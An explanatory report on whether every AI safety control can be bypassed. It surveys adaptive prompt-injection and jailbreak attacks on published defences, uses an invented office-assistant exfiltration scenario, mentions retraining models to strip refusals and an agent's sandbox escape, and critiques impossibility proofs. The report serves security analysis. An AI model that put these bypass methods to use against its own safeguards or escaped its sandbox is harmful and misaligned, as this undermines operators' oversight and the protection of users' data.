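# Whether every defensive layer for AI systems can be bypassed, and how to choose controls if it can

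## What it means to bypass a control

To prevent harm, developers of AI systems train chatbots to refuse certain requests, filter their inputs and outputs, and withhold tools or network connections. Many security researchers hold that an attacker can get around any such measure, a view usually shortened to "every layer can be bypassed". That phrase is ambiguous. One person may mean that a successful attack exists somewhere among all possible inputs, and another may mean that nobody should deploy the system. Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the other.

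In this report, a *control* is any measure taken to prevent or limit harm from an AI system. A *layer* is one of several controls that an attack must get past. Security engineers call using several layers defence in depth.

### The main controls

Trained refusals are built into the model. According to The Indian Express, developers show a model thousands of requests that it should not answer, and from these it learns to recognise other forbidden requests, with only partial success. Classifiers sit outside the model. An input classifier sorts what reaches the model into allowed and disallowed, and an output classifier does the same for what the model produces. Permissions fix which files, tools and recipients the system may use. Isolation, or sandboxing, cuts the system off from the outside world, for instance by denying it internet access. This makes a system much easier to oversee (Bengio,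 Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), but it does not suit a system whose job is to act in the world.

Monitoring means inspecting a system while it runs, so that the operator can log activity, flag what looks abnormal, close an account or shut the system down. Finally, a developer can limit who gets access. Bengio and colleagues describe options ranging from models no outsider can use to models anyone may download. A developer can also check customers' identities, which *Beyond Training* (2026) lists among OpenAI's recommendations to businesses that build on its models.

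Some of these controls are *detectors*, which must judge whether an input, output or action is harmful. Classifiers, most monitoring and human reviewers who approve each action are detectors. Trained refusals are too, because the model has to tell a forbidden request from a permitted one. Other controls are *restrictions*, which remove an option regardless of the input. If a system has no network connection, no wording of a request can create one, so a restriction can sometimes carry a guarantee that detectors lack.

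The difference between detectors and restrictions also applies to human work. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a customer service agent who can give refunds and whom some customers will try to mislead. Spotting false complaints is a detector's task, and OpenAI compares the automated version to detecting a lie, often without the context needed to recognize it. A cap on the refunds any one customer can receive is a restriction, and it still applies when the agent believes the lie.

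Microsoft (2025) draws a similar line between probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. The two divisions mostly match, but they differ on a list of banned phrases. Such a list is not random, since it always returns the same verdict for the same text. It is still a detector, and a poor one, because it relies on wording to detect harm and an attacker can reword.

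Both kinds of control cause *false refusals*, which are harmless requests or actions that a control blocks. A classifier causes one when it quarantines a supplier's invoice, and a rule against writing to outsiders causes one each time an employee wants to answer a customer.

### An office assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant built on a language model, which reads incoming email, summarises it, and drafts and sends messages. Four layers protect the company:

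- an input classifier checks each email before it reaches the model and quarantines those that look like attacks;
- trained refusals lead the model to decline instructions that it recognises as harmful;
- an output check scans each outgoing message for confidential material;
- a permission on the mail server lets the assistant write only to colleagues.

The first three of these are detectors and the permission is a restriction.

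Such a system faces two kinds of attack. A *jailbreak* is a prompt or method that a user uses to get a model to do what its developer has forbidden, as when an employee persuades the assistant to write threats. A *prompt injection* is a set of instructions, hidden in material that an AI system reads, that turns the system against its user or operator. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by whether the attacker defeats the wishes of the model's designer, as in a jailbreak, or those of the user, as in a prompt injection. Injection is possible because a language model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's email as one run of text. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that the model only predicts the next piece of text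 and makes no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

The attacker here is a stranger who wants the company's salary list. He writes what looks like a routine follow-up to a meeting and includes a request for the assistant to forward him the list. Whether the four layers are good enough depends on the *threat model*, the assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and can spend. Nasr and colleagues, for example, distinguish attackers who have complete knowledge of a model's internals, attackers who receive its numerical scores, and attackers who receive only its final output. The stranger has less information than any of them. The assistant is allowed to write only to colleagues, so he never gets a reply and cannot easily tell which layer stopped him. Controls that are adequate against him may be useless against an employee who can experiment with the assistant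 all day.

An *adaptive attacker* studies a control and adjusts the attack to it. The *cost of bypass* is the money, time, skill and access the attacker needs to find and use a working attack. Testers more often report an *attack success rate*, which is the share of either attack attempts or harmful requests that get past a control in a test. These two rates can differ widely. If every harmful request takes exactly ten attempts to succeed, the rate is 10 per cent by attempts and 100 per cent by requests.

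### Bypasses and other failures

To *bypass* a control is to obtain the outcome it is meant to prevent, either by fooling the control or by taking a route it does not cover. The stranger fools the input classifier if his email scores as harmless. He gets around the permission if he has the salary list sent to an internal mailing list that includes an outside contractor. The restriction works as designed, because every message goes to an approved address, but the salary list still leaves the company.

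Whether an attack bypasses a control therefore depends on what the control was meant to prevent. Microsoft points out that an attacker could trick an assistant into sending fraudulent links to the user's colleagues, who would receive them from a trusted sender. Allowing the assistant to write only to colleagues doesn't prevent this. The fraudulent links bypass that restriction only if the company relied on it to prevent fraud as well as to keep data inside the company.

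Controls also fail without an attacker. The output check may miss a confidential paragraph in a message that an employee requested in good faith, or the assistant may attach the wrong file. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026) excludes such random errors from its catalogue of attacks on AI agents, but they can do the same harm as an attack. According to course slides from UT Austin, either an attacker or an accident may control the email that steers an agent. An error rate measured on ordinary mail predicts the errors on next month's ordinary mail, but an attacker looks for inputs on which the control fails and sends those. An attacker can also exploit random errors by sending the same email repeatedly until the check misses it, even if the check misses only one in a hundred.

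A misconfiguration is a gap between the control the company specified and the control it has. For example, an administrator might enter a partner firm's whole domain in the list of colleagues. A product's design can make this more likely. According to *Beyond Training*, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents supplies a framework for guardrails but leaves the rules to whoever builds the application, so a buyer can have the framework in place without any useful rules.

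Someone may also have switched the control off, perhaps because the output check held up too many harmless messages. An attacker can use either opening, but his success is evidence about how the company administers the control, and only weak evidence about how the control performs when it is on and correctly set up. The case is different if the attacker switches the control off himself. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove its refusals, and this is a bypass if the developer relied on those refusals to prevent misuse.

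### Four claims in one sentence

"Every layer can be bypassed" can mean at least four things:

- *The existence claim*: for each layer, some successful attack exists.
- *The feasibility claim*: for each layer, someone can find such an attack at a cost they would be willing and able to pay.
- *The single-attack claim*: one attack can beat all the layers together.
- *The harm claim*: the attack leads to serious harm.

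People slide down this list easily, and each step needs an argument of its own.

The input classifier assigns each possible email to "pass" or "quarantine", and there are so many possible emails that it would be surprising if no malicious one passed. Suppose, with invented figures, that one malicious draft in ten million passes and that the stranger can send fifty before the mail team blocks him. If he can only guess, his chance of success is about one in 200,000. Similarly, every password-protected account has a string that opens it, but nobody concludes that every account is open. The stranger's odds are much better if he can buy a copy of the classifier, because he can then test drafts for as long as he likes and send only one that works. A bypass exists in both situations, but finding it may be feasible only when he has the copy.

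Now grant the feasibility claim for all four layers. Suppose testers try four emails against each layer on its own, with the others removed, and get these results (again invented):

| Email | Input classifier | Trained refusals | Output check | Permission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disguises its request | Gets past | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Tells a persuasive cover story | Stopped | Gets past | Stopped | Stopped |
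| Asks for the list in altered form | Stopped | Stopped | Gets past | Stopped |
| Names an internal mailing list with an outside member | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Gets past |

Every column contains a success, so each layer has an attack that beats it. No row contains four, so none of these emails beats every layer. The two statements use the same words in a different order. "For each layer there is an attack" allows a different attack for each layer; "there is one attack for every layer" demands the same attack throughout. In the language of sets, let A₁ to A₄ be the sets of attacks that beat each layer. The first statement requires only that none of the four sets is empty. The second requires that they have a member in common, and four non-empty sets may have none. Every lock in a building has a key, and it doesn't follow that there is a master key. (A burglar could carry all four keys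 and use them in turn. The stranger's one email has to get through all four layers by itself.)

None of this shows that the company is safe. The stranger will try to merge the four tricks into a single email, which may or may not work. The disguise that gets a request past the classifier might also make it unintelligible to the model. But if the input classifier and the output check both rest on the same underlying model, one blind spot could let an attack past both. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one weakness makes several layers fail together. So results for separate layers don't show whether a single attack can bypass them all. Such an attack is also not the same as a *universal jailbreak*, which is one reusable jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain but may defeat only one layer.

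Finally, suppose one email gets past all four layers and a confidential file reaches the stranger. The harm is serious if the file is the salary list, but very small if the assistant had access to nothing more sensitive than room bookings, even though the controls failed just as completely in both cases. The harm also depends on what the company does next, such as whether it notices within the hour and can revoke a leaked password before anyone uses it. Microsoft applies a related test to prompt injection. It treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it affects security, for example when data leaks or the system takes an action its user did not intend, because many injections influence a model's output without any such effect. A buyer needs to know the *remaining risk*, which is the likelihood and size of the harm still expected once the controls are in place, and a report showing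 only that an attack worked provides neither.

### Which claim each side has in mind

When theorists say a control can be bypassed, they usually mean that a bypass exists. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) defines a guardrail as a machine that decides whether another program may run on a given input. The guardrail is "sound" if it blocks every dangerous program and "complete" if it blocks only dangerous ones, so that it has no false refusals. The paper argues that, for any non-trivial class of dangerous programs, no algorithm can be both, and that no finite blocklist can be sound. These definitions don't cover the resources an attacker would need. NIST, the US standards institute, goes a little further in its summary of a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev. It says that there will always be a prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules, and that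 "it's just a matter of finding it". The word "just" implies that finding the prompt is feasible, which a proof that it exists does not show.

People who attack systems for a living tend to mean the feasibility claim, often about one layer at a time. Matt Fredrikson, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who runs the security company Gray Swan AI, told reporters that "determined individuals can bypass" guardrails, sometimes without much effort. Nasr and colleagues fall between the two camps. They build working attacks, which goes further than proving that attacks exist. But they test each defence in isolation, assume an attacker with a lot of computing power, and say they aim to learn whether a defence is effective, not how hard it is to break.

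Developers mostly concede the existence claim but dispute what people infer from it. OpenAI has written that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). It rejects the harm claim, however, and designs its agents to limit the damage a successful manipulation can do. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in The Indian Express disputed the single-attack claim: "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others." This is logically correct, but some other attack may still get past all of them. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) similarly says that current techniques are all flawed but that layering them can protect much better.

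Fredrikson and the Anthropic spokesperson could therefore both be right. By contrast, a vendor who describes a product as impossible to bypass denies that a bypass exists at all. OpenAI does not claim this about its own browser.

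## The argument from the record of broken defences

The feasibility claim rests mostly on experience. Capable attackers who studied past defences broke nearly all of them, and new defences resemble the old ones, so new defences will probably break as well. This argument can't settle anything about a particular product. How much weight a buyer should give it depends on who attacked the past defences, how they chose their targets, and whether the next defence is similar to the ones they broke.

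### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

The broadest recent test comes from Nasr and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In October 2025 they reported attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, drawn from four families:

- Three defences change the prompt. Spotlighting, for example, marks off the trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it.
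- Three retrain the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign is one of these.
- Four place a separate classifier before or after the model: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Two rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. MELON runs an agent a second time with a dummy task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action again, the instruction probably came from the material it was reading, and MELON raises an alarm.

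Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, but they had generally tested against a fixed list of known attacks or a generic automated attack given little computation. Nasr and colleagues instead used attackers that repeatedly propose an attack, score the result, and keep and revise the promising attempts. They ran this loop in four ways. The first used gradients, calculations from inside a model that indicate which changes to a text would help the attacker. The second used reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model by trial and error. In the third, a search method, a language model rewrote the best earlier attempts. The fourth used human attackers, with more than 500 people taking part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

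The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. Against MetaSecAlign, a fixed attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for these attacks. The search method succeeded against MELON 76 per cent of the time with no information about the defence and 95 per cent when given its design. Among the classifiers, PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate, at 71 per cent. The search and human attackers both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of them, and at least one person succeeded in every one.

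These percentages are shares of scenarios, not attempts, and the search method had up to 800 tries at each scenario. In the human competition, no more than 2.4 per cent of submissions got past MELON on any of the six models that ran it. So a defence can stop 97 attempts in every 100 and still count as broken. Calling it broken is fair if the attacker can keep trying without consequence, but less fair if an early failure alerts somebody.

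### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers had already seen defences for image classifiers broken. An *adversarial example* is an input, typically a picture, altered very slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods early on and showed that attackers could evade all of them.

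In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference. The standard attack calculates how changing each pixel affects the classifier's error, then adjusts the picture to increase that error. Seven of the defences worked by spoiling this calculation, for instance by adding randomness or a step with no usable slope. The classifier still made the same mistakes, but they were harder for an attacker to find. Athalye and colleagues found ways to approximate the result of the calculation, and beat six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

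After this, most researchers began testing their defences against adaptive attacks, but it didn't help much. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 newer defences, nearly all of which had passed their developers' own adaptive tests. All 13 failed, and most added no robustness. The developers had often reused attacks built for other defences. A paper's claim that a defence was "tested against adaptive attacks" is therefore weak evidence unless the reader knows how hard the testers tried to break it.

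Two of the nine defences from 2018 survived, though. Both used adversarial training, in which the developer generates attacks on the model during training and teaches it to label them correctly. The better of the two still labelled 47 per cent of pictures correctly under attack, on a set where an ordinary model labels about 95 per cent correctly when not under attack. Athalye and colleagues did not overturn the claims made for it, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still counts the technique as robust in practice. Adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures, scales poorly to large models, and does not protect against kinds of alteration that the developer left out of training. Some other defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but it typically covers only changes even smaller than those a person would fail to notice.

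### Later tests on language models

Web agents, which click and type on a user's behalf, are a newer target. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, built 360 mock web pages with deceptive pop-ups and gave an automated attacker up to ten rounds of feedback on each. They tried 10 defence configurations on agents that see only screenshots and 11 on agents that also receive a list of the page's elements. The attack success rate averaged about 92 per cent for both types of agent.

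This result resembles the one from October 2025, but adaptation contributed much less to it. In 16 of the 21 configurations, the pages succeeded at least 87 per cent of the time before the attacker adapted anything, which is close to the rate with no defence. Adaptation greatly increased the success rate against only three defences. Success against SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots, rose from 16 to 81 per cent on one type of agent and from 24 to 78 per cent on the other. On the screenshot-only agents, success also rose from 61 to 88 per cent against DeAction, which compares each action with the user's task, and from 37 to 70 per cent against ICD, which shows the agent worked examples of cautious behaviour.

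The WARD detector shows why so many defences initially failed. It stopped every attack in an older set of pop-ups that stated their malicious request openly. The new pop-ups looked innocent and kept their destination off the screen, and 87 to 92 per cent of them got past it. When Zhang and colleagues retrained WARD on the new pages, attack success fell to zero, but the detector then flagged 39 per cent of harmless pop-ups on one type of agent and 77 per cent on the other. The main experiments used one small agent model, which also replaced DeAction's original guard model, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere, although successful pages still worked more than 80 per cent of the time against two other models.

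Other tests support this but differ on the size of the effect. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites work by Zhan and others, who beat all eight of the prompt-injection defences they tried, each more than half the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, on a small model, adapting the attacks raised the average success rate from 22 to 42 per cent. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign each let through at most 50 per cent of attacks in that test, whereas Nasr and colleagues had achieved success rates of 71 to 96 per cent against the same three. The gap could be due to a weaker attacker or to a small model that often fails to carry out the injected task.

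One result goes against the trend. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of nine defence configurations against more than 20,000 attacks. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked the secrets the testers had planted. The exception used ordinary application code to check each response before delivery, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. A planted secret is unusually easy to detect, so this doesn't show that the same kind of check would recognise harmful advice.

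### Which defences get into the record

Nobody has drawn a random sample of defences and attacked it. Tramèr and colleagues came closest to a neutral procedure: they chose defences that had passed peer review at leading conferences, took only one where two shared an idea, and reported on every defence they had initially selected, whatever the result. But Athalye and colleagues left out two defences that came with proofs. Nasr and colleagues skipped a group of "plan-then-execute" designs, such as CaMeL, which settle what an agent will do before it reads any untrusted text. Their reason was sensible, since the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios, and they add that such designs suit only a limited range of tasks. But the 12 defences in their tally all depend, in one way or another, on telling an attack apart from ordinary text, so the record provides very little evidence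 about restrictions on what an agent can do.

It is less clear how published defences compare with those that companies deploy. The two groups overlap, since Model Armor is a commercial product and attacks got past it 90 per cent of the time when it protected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Still, a deployed system usually has several controls, and its operator can ban accounts and repair weaknesses. The operator may also keep the design secret, whereas Nasr and colleagues gave their reinforcement-learning attacker the methods section of each defence's paper. But secrecy can also leave mistakes undetected, because no outside reviewer has checked a design that the vendor never published.

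The available tests of widely used models at least show that none of this makes them immune. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models over 271,000 times. They succeeded 8,648 times and breached every model. However, the success rate was only 0.5 to 8.5 per cent, depending on the model, and the attackers could see the whole conversation, which few real attackers can. The UK AI Security Institute has also found weaknesses in every system it tested, although the research group FAR.AI failed to break two models.

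The argument also assumes that new defences resemble old ones. *Position* (2025), a paper on the state of research into attacks on machine learning, gives a reason to expect new defences to be no better. Progress was slow even on the toy problem of slightly altered pictures, and the problems language models pose are harder to define, solve and evaluate. However, at least one recent model has improved a good deal.

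Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested seven models in 100 scenarios, with the Gemini models' external filters switched off. Human attacks from the public competition already worked less than 1 per cent of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, so the researchers used a group of cooperating AI agents, with up to 320 tries per scenario. Six of the seven models resisted in only 1 to 10 per cent of the scenarios. The seventh, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 66 per cent, and in 87 per cent over the first 150 tries. When weaker Gemini models attacked, Argon resisted in every scenario over those 150 tries. Trained resistance can therefore get much better, but the strongest attacker in the study was Argon itself, so a developer who improves the defending model may be improving the attacker too.

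### What twelve out of twelve proves

Even on the generous assumption that the 12 defences from October 2025 were a random draw from all defences, the fact that all 12 broke does not show that every defence is breakable. If a share *p* of all defences is breakable, the chance that all 12 would break is *p*¹². If half were breakable, that chance would be 1 in 4,096, so that value can be rejected. If nine in ten were breakable, it would be 28 per cent, which is not surprising. The usual convention is to reject any value of *p* that gives the observed result a chance below 5 per cent. Solving *p*¹² = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.78, so with 95 per cent confidence at least 78 per cent of defences are breakable, and as many as one in five might hold.

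These assumptions fail, however. Nasr and colleagues name three plan-then-execute designs among the defences they skipped. Counting these as unbroken changes the tally to 12 out of 15 and lowers the bound to 56 per cent. The 12 also weren't independent trials. Three of the four classifiers are small language models trained on a mix of harmless prompts and known attacks, so one would expect them to fail together. If each family counts as a single trial, the tally is four out of four and the lower bound is only 47 per cent. Adding the 32 image defences would narrow the interval without removing the bias.

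None of these figures is the right one, because nobody has a complete list of defences to sample from. How the defences failed is more persuasive than how many did. The defences worked in quite different ways, and their authors had mostly reported excellent results. Yet Tramèr and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues both say that existing techniques were enough to break them once adapted to each defence.

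### What a broken defence is still worth

Nasr and colleagues call a defence not robust if any adaptive attack succeeds against it. A buyer also wants to know how it compares with having no defence. Their results for the search method, on a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks, allow a rough comparison:

| Defence | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
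| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 39% |

PIGuard gave Gemini the most protection, but the agent then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Spotlighting was useless on Gemini but apparently quite helpful on GPT-5 Mini. The GPT-5 Mini result should be treated with caution because the search ran only once per scenario and its results vary a lot between runs. The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of defence, and GPT-5 Mini with no defence did better than Gemini with most of the defences. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well.

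Some of these defences do much better against an attacker who doesn't adapt. A standard fixed attack succeeded 30 per cent of the time on unprotected Gemini and never when PIGuard or MELON was in place. Nasr and colleagues therefore describe detectors as a "useful—but limited" component.

There is little published evidence on how much effort a bypass takes, but Nasr and colleagues report how many queries their search needed. Where it succeeded, the median ranged from 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. On Gemini, PIGuard raised the median from 13 to 46. This is a trivial obstacle for someone with a private copy of the system, but it may be a serious one for a stranger who emails the office assistant and never gets a reply.

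### The expectation to start from

The record gives strong reason to presume that a skilled attacker who can query a new control repeatedly will find a way past it. This applies to controls that have to recognise attacks and that their makers have tested only in-house or on a fixed list of attacks. Nine to one seems a fair estimate of the odds, though it is a judgement rather than a calculated figure. A reported attack success rate near zero should hardly change that estimate, because most of the defences that were later broken had the same reported rate. A failed attempt by capable outsiders with a stated budget should lower the odds considerably.

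Such an attacker's success rate is much harder to predict, since two studies of the same defences found rates that differed by tens of percentage points. The presumption is also weaker where the attacker gets few tries and no feedback. The record includes almost no trials of restrictions, so a buyer has to judge them on other grounds.

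## The argument from mathematical limits

However many defences attackers break, the next one might hold. A mathematical proof could remove that doubt because it would also cover controls that nobody has built yet. Researchers published several such proofs in 2025 and 2026. Each proof rests on assumptions about the system, the policy and the control, and a result can mean something quite different when quoted without its assumptions.

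### NIST's proof from Gödel

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) gives the best known of these proofs, which applies a famous theorem of logic to AI guardrails. The peer-reviewed *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May. NIST, Vassilev's employer, announced the result in June, and Help Net Security soon reported it under the headline *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

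Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic whose proofs a machine can check leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev uses a version about compressing text, which Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. A very short program can print "ab" a million times, but the shortest program that prints the results of a million coin tosses is usually about as long as the list of results. Chaitin showed that, for any proof checker, there is some limit on program length, and the checker can never verify that a particular string needs a program longer than that limit, even though nearly all long strings do.

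In the preprint of the article, Vassilev calls any guardrail a "checker", which accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. He writes Γ for the set of prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". Γ is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Pick a number *n*. For each prompt *x* in Γ, consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits".
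2. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, the statement is true of infinitely many prompts in it.
3. Write a search program that goes through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts the statement.
4. The search program has to contain the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, and a fixed amount of other code. For a large enough *n*, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
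5. If the search program ever output a prompt, that prompt would have a program shorter than *n* bits, and the checker would have accepted a false statement. So the search never succeeds, and the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

Vassilev concludes from this that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy", but that doesn't follow. The fact that the checker can't verify is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without determining how compressible it is. The proof also takes all its prompts from Γ, which by definition contains only prompts that the policy blocks.

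A filter that refuses everything shows the gap. Its Γ contains every possible prompt, all five steps go through, and there are prompts whose incompressibility the checker can't verify, but none of them gets past the filter. More realistically, suppose a bank's chatbot accepts 50 fixed questions and rejects all other text. The theorem still applies in full, but an attacker can't get anything harmful out of the chatbot unless one of the 50 questions is harmful.

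A further problem is that the search program, as written, must determine which prompts belong to Γ. A filter could run the same procedure and block exactly those prompts, so the proof assumes a procedure that would make a perfect input filter possible.

Changing the statement to one about prompts doesn't rescue the argument. Vassilev gives "*x* is an adversarial prompt that Π deems unacceptable" (where Π is the policy) as an example of what a checker might have to verify, and a filter that couldn't verify this would have some difficulty. But the proof doesn't produce an unverifiable statement of that kind, and even if it did, the filter could block every prompt that it can't prove harmless.

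Vassilev also argues informally that a finite set of rules can't handle the endless ambiguity of language. But a single rule, such as "reject anything not on this list", can cover infinitely many prompts. Ambiguity is still a good reason to expect detectors to make mistakes, and the record of broken defences supports this, but the reason is empirical and Gödel's theorem doesn't strengthen it.

### The version for real context windows

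Real models accept prompts only up to a fixed length, the context window, so Γ is finite. Vassilev offers a separate theorem for finite Γ and splits its proof into two cases. In one, programs of at most *n* bits can output every prompt in Γ, so the statement about program length is false for every prompt. Vassilev counts the checker's failure to verify this false statement as satisfying the theorem, but the theorem requires a *true* statement that the checker can't verify, and a checker is supposed to leave false statements unverified.

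In the other case, some prompt in Γ does need a program longer than *n* bits, and Vassilev repeats the original argument, in which *n* grows until the search program is shorter than *n*. With a finite window, *n* can't grow indefinitely, because a program that simply prints a prompt is only slightly longer than the prompt. The search program also has to include the checker. At Vassilev's average of four characters per token, a window of a million tokens holds about 32 million bits, while a classifier with a billion eight-bit parameters takes up 8 billion bits. For a checker of that size, no *n* is both larger than the search program and small enough for the statement to be true.

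A checker could also contain a table of every true statement of this kind about every prompt that fits in the window. Nobody could build such a table, but the theorem is supposed to hold for any checker. Vassilev is right that no organisation could test every prompt in a modern window. That limits what testing can establish, but it doesn't show that any untested prompt would get through.

There seems to be no published critique of the proof so far. But *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), which uses similar mathematics, reaches the much narrower conclusion that any sound verifier will fail to certify some sufficiently complex cases that comply with the policy. Such a failure is a false refusal and lets no harm through.

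NIST recommends three measures based on the proof. Red teams, who attack a system on its owner's behalf, should search constantly for new adversarial prompts. Developers should keep updating their guardrails against the prompts that red teams find. Organisations should prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This advice is sensible, but the record of broken defences is enough reason to follow it, even without the theorem. The theorem, as NIST describes it, would even make updating look pointless, since an updated set of guardrails is still finite. But updates are worthwhile if they make bypasses harder to find, and Vassilev says the aim is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can spend.

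### Judging what a program or text will do

A sounder argument for limits goes back to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice generalised the result to questions about what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. Unless the answer is the same for all programs, such a question is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every program. In 1987 Fred Cohen showed that detecting computer viruses is also undecidable. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector clears it, so either verdict would be wrong. Antivirus software still became useful because its users can tolerate some mistakes.

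*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) applies these results to language models. It treats a policy as a set of forbidden outputs and a guard as an algorithm that passes or blocks each output. Like *Pandora's Toolbox*, it calls a guard *sound* if the guard blocks everything forbidden. A *permissive* guard passes everything permitted, and an *exact* guard does both. The main theorem assumes a model that can produce any finite string of text. For such a model, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always determines correctly whether an output is forbidden.

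An exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, because an algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard, and an exact guard's verdicts decide the policy. If the policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many, adding a list of exceptions would make it exact. A sound guard never passes a forbidden output, so it must refuse infinitely many permitted ones.

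Whether a perfect guard is possible therefore depends on the policy. A list of banned phrases is decidable, and a simple program can enforce it exactly. A policy that forbids every false statement of arithmetic is undecidable, and so is one that forbids every program that would perform a certain action. A ban on messages that would lead a reader to do harm is also undecidable if the reader carries out any instructions exactly and has unlimited time and memory. No human reader can do that, and Amer and colleagues point out that they have not proved a theorem about persuasion. The theorem also doesn't apply to a ban on "harmful advice" until somebody defines exactly which strings the ban covers.

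*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) looks more closely at which errors are unavoidable. In its scenario, an AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. A program must never perform one forbidden action, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe. The gatekeeper has no time limit, but it must back every approval with finite evidence that a machine can check.

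A violation of this rule is easy to confirm, at least in principle, by running the program until it opens the safe and keeping the record. Compliance is harder to confirm. Suppose a program first works on a puzzle and opens the safe only if it finds a solution. The program complies exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and a gatekeeper that could certify every compliant program of this form could solve the halting problem. One such program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the gatekeeper can't certify the program until somebody proves the conjecture.

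Finite evidence can't always show whether a program follows or breaks two other rules. The first requires the program to publish the same output whatever the value of a secret, and the second requires it to answer every request eventually. If two runs use different values of the secret and only one has published something so far, the program hasn't necessarily broken the first rule, because the other run may just be slow.

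*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) applies the same asymmetry to sandboxes, using the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as its example. A single escape by OpenAI's agents proved that their test environment was unsafe, but no finite number of tests without an escape could have proved it safe.

### From "unprovable" to "breakable"

This asymmetry also shows why we can't infer that a control will fail just because nobody can prove that it won't. Suppose it is impossible to prove or disprove, from some reliable set of axioms, that a program obeys a "never" rule. Any violation would leave a finite record that disproves obedience, so there is no violation and the program is safe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) similarly concludes from Gödel's theorem that some very capable AI systems would be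 safe even though no proof within a given framework could show it.

*Provably safe systems* (2023) contains the best argument on the other side. It argues that because a computer has only finitely many states, there must be some way to violate any safety property that has no proof. This is correct for a fully specified machine, because checking every state it can reach would either find a violation or prove that none exists. But the argument requires that no proof of any length exists. Much more often, nobody has found a proof or a particular checker can't verify one, and neither implies that a violation exists. Vassilev's theorem doesn't show that no proof exists, since it concerns what one checker can verify about the length of programs.

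### Finite machines and slow checks

Undecidability doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because they are finite and their outputs have a maximum length. Amer and colleagues accept this. With a maximum length, there are only finitely many forbidden outputs, so an exact guard could list them all. But the list could be impossibly long.

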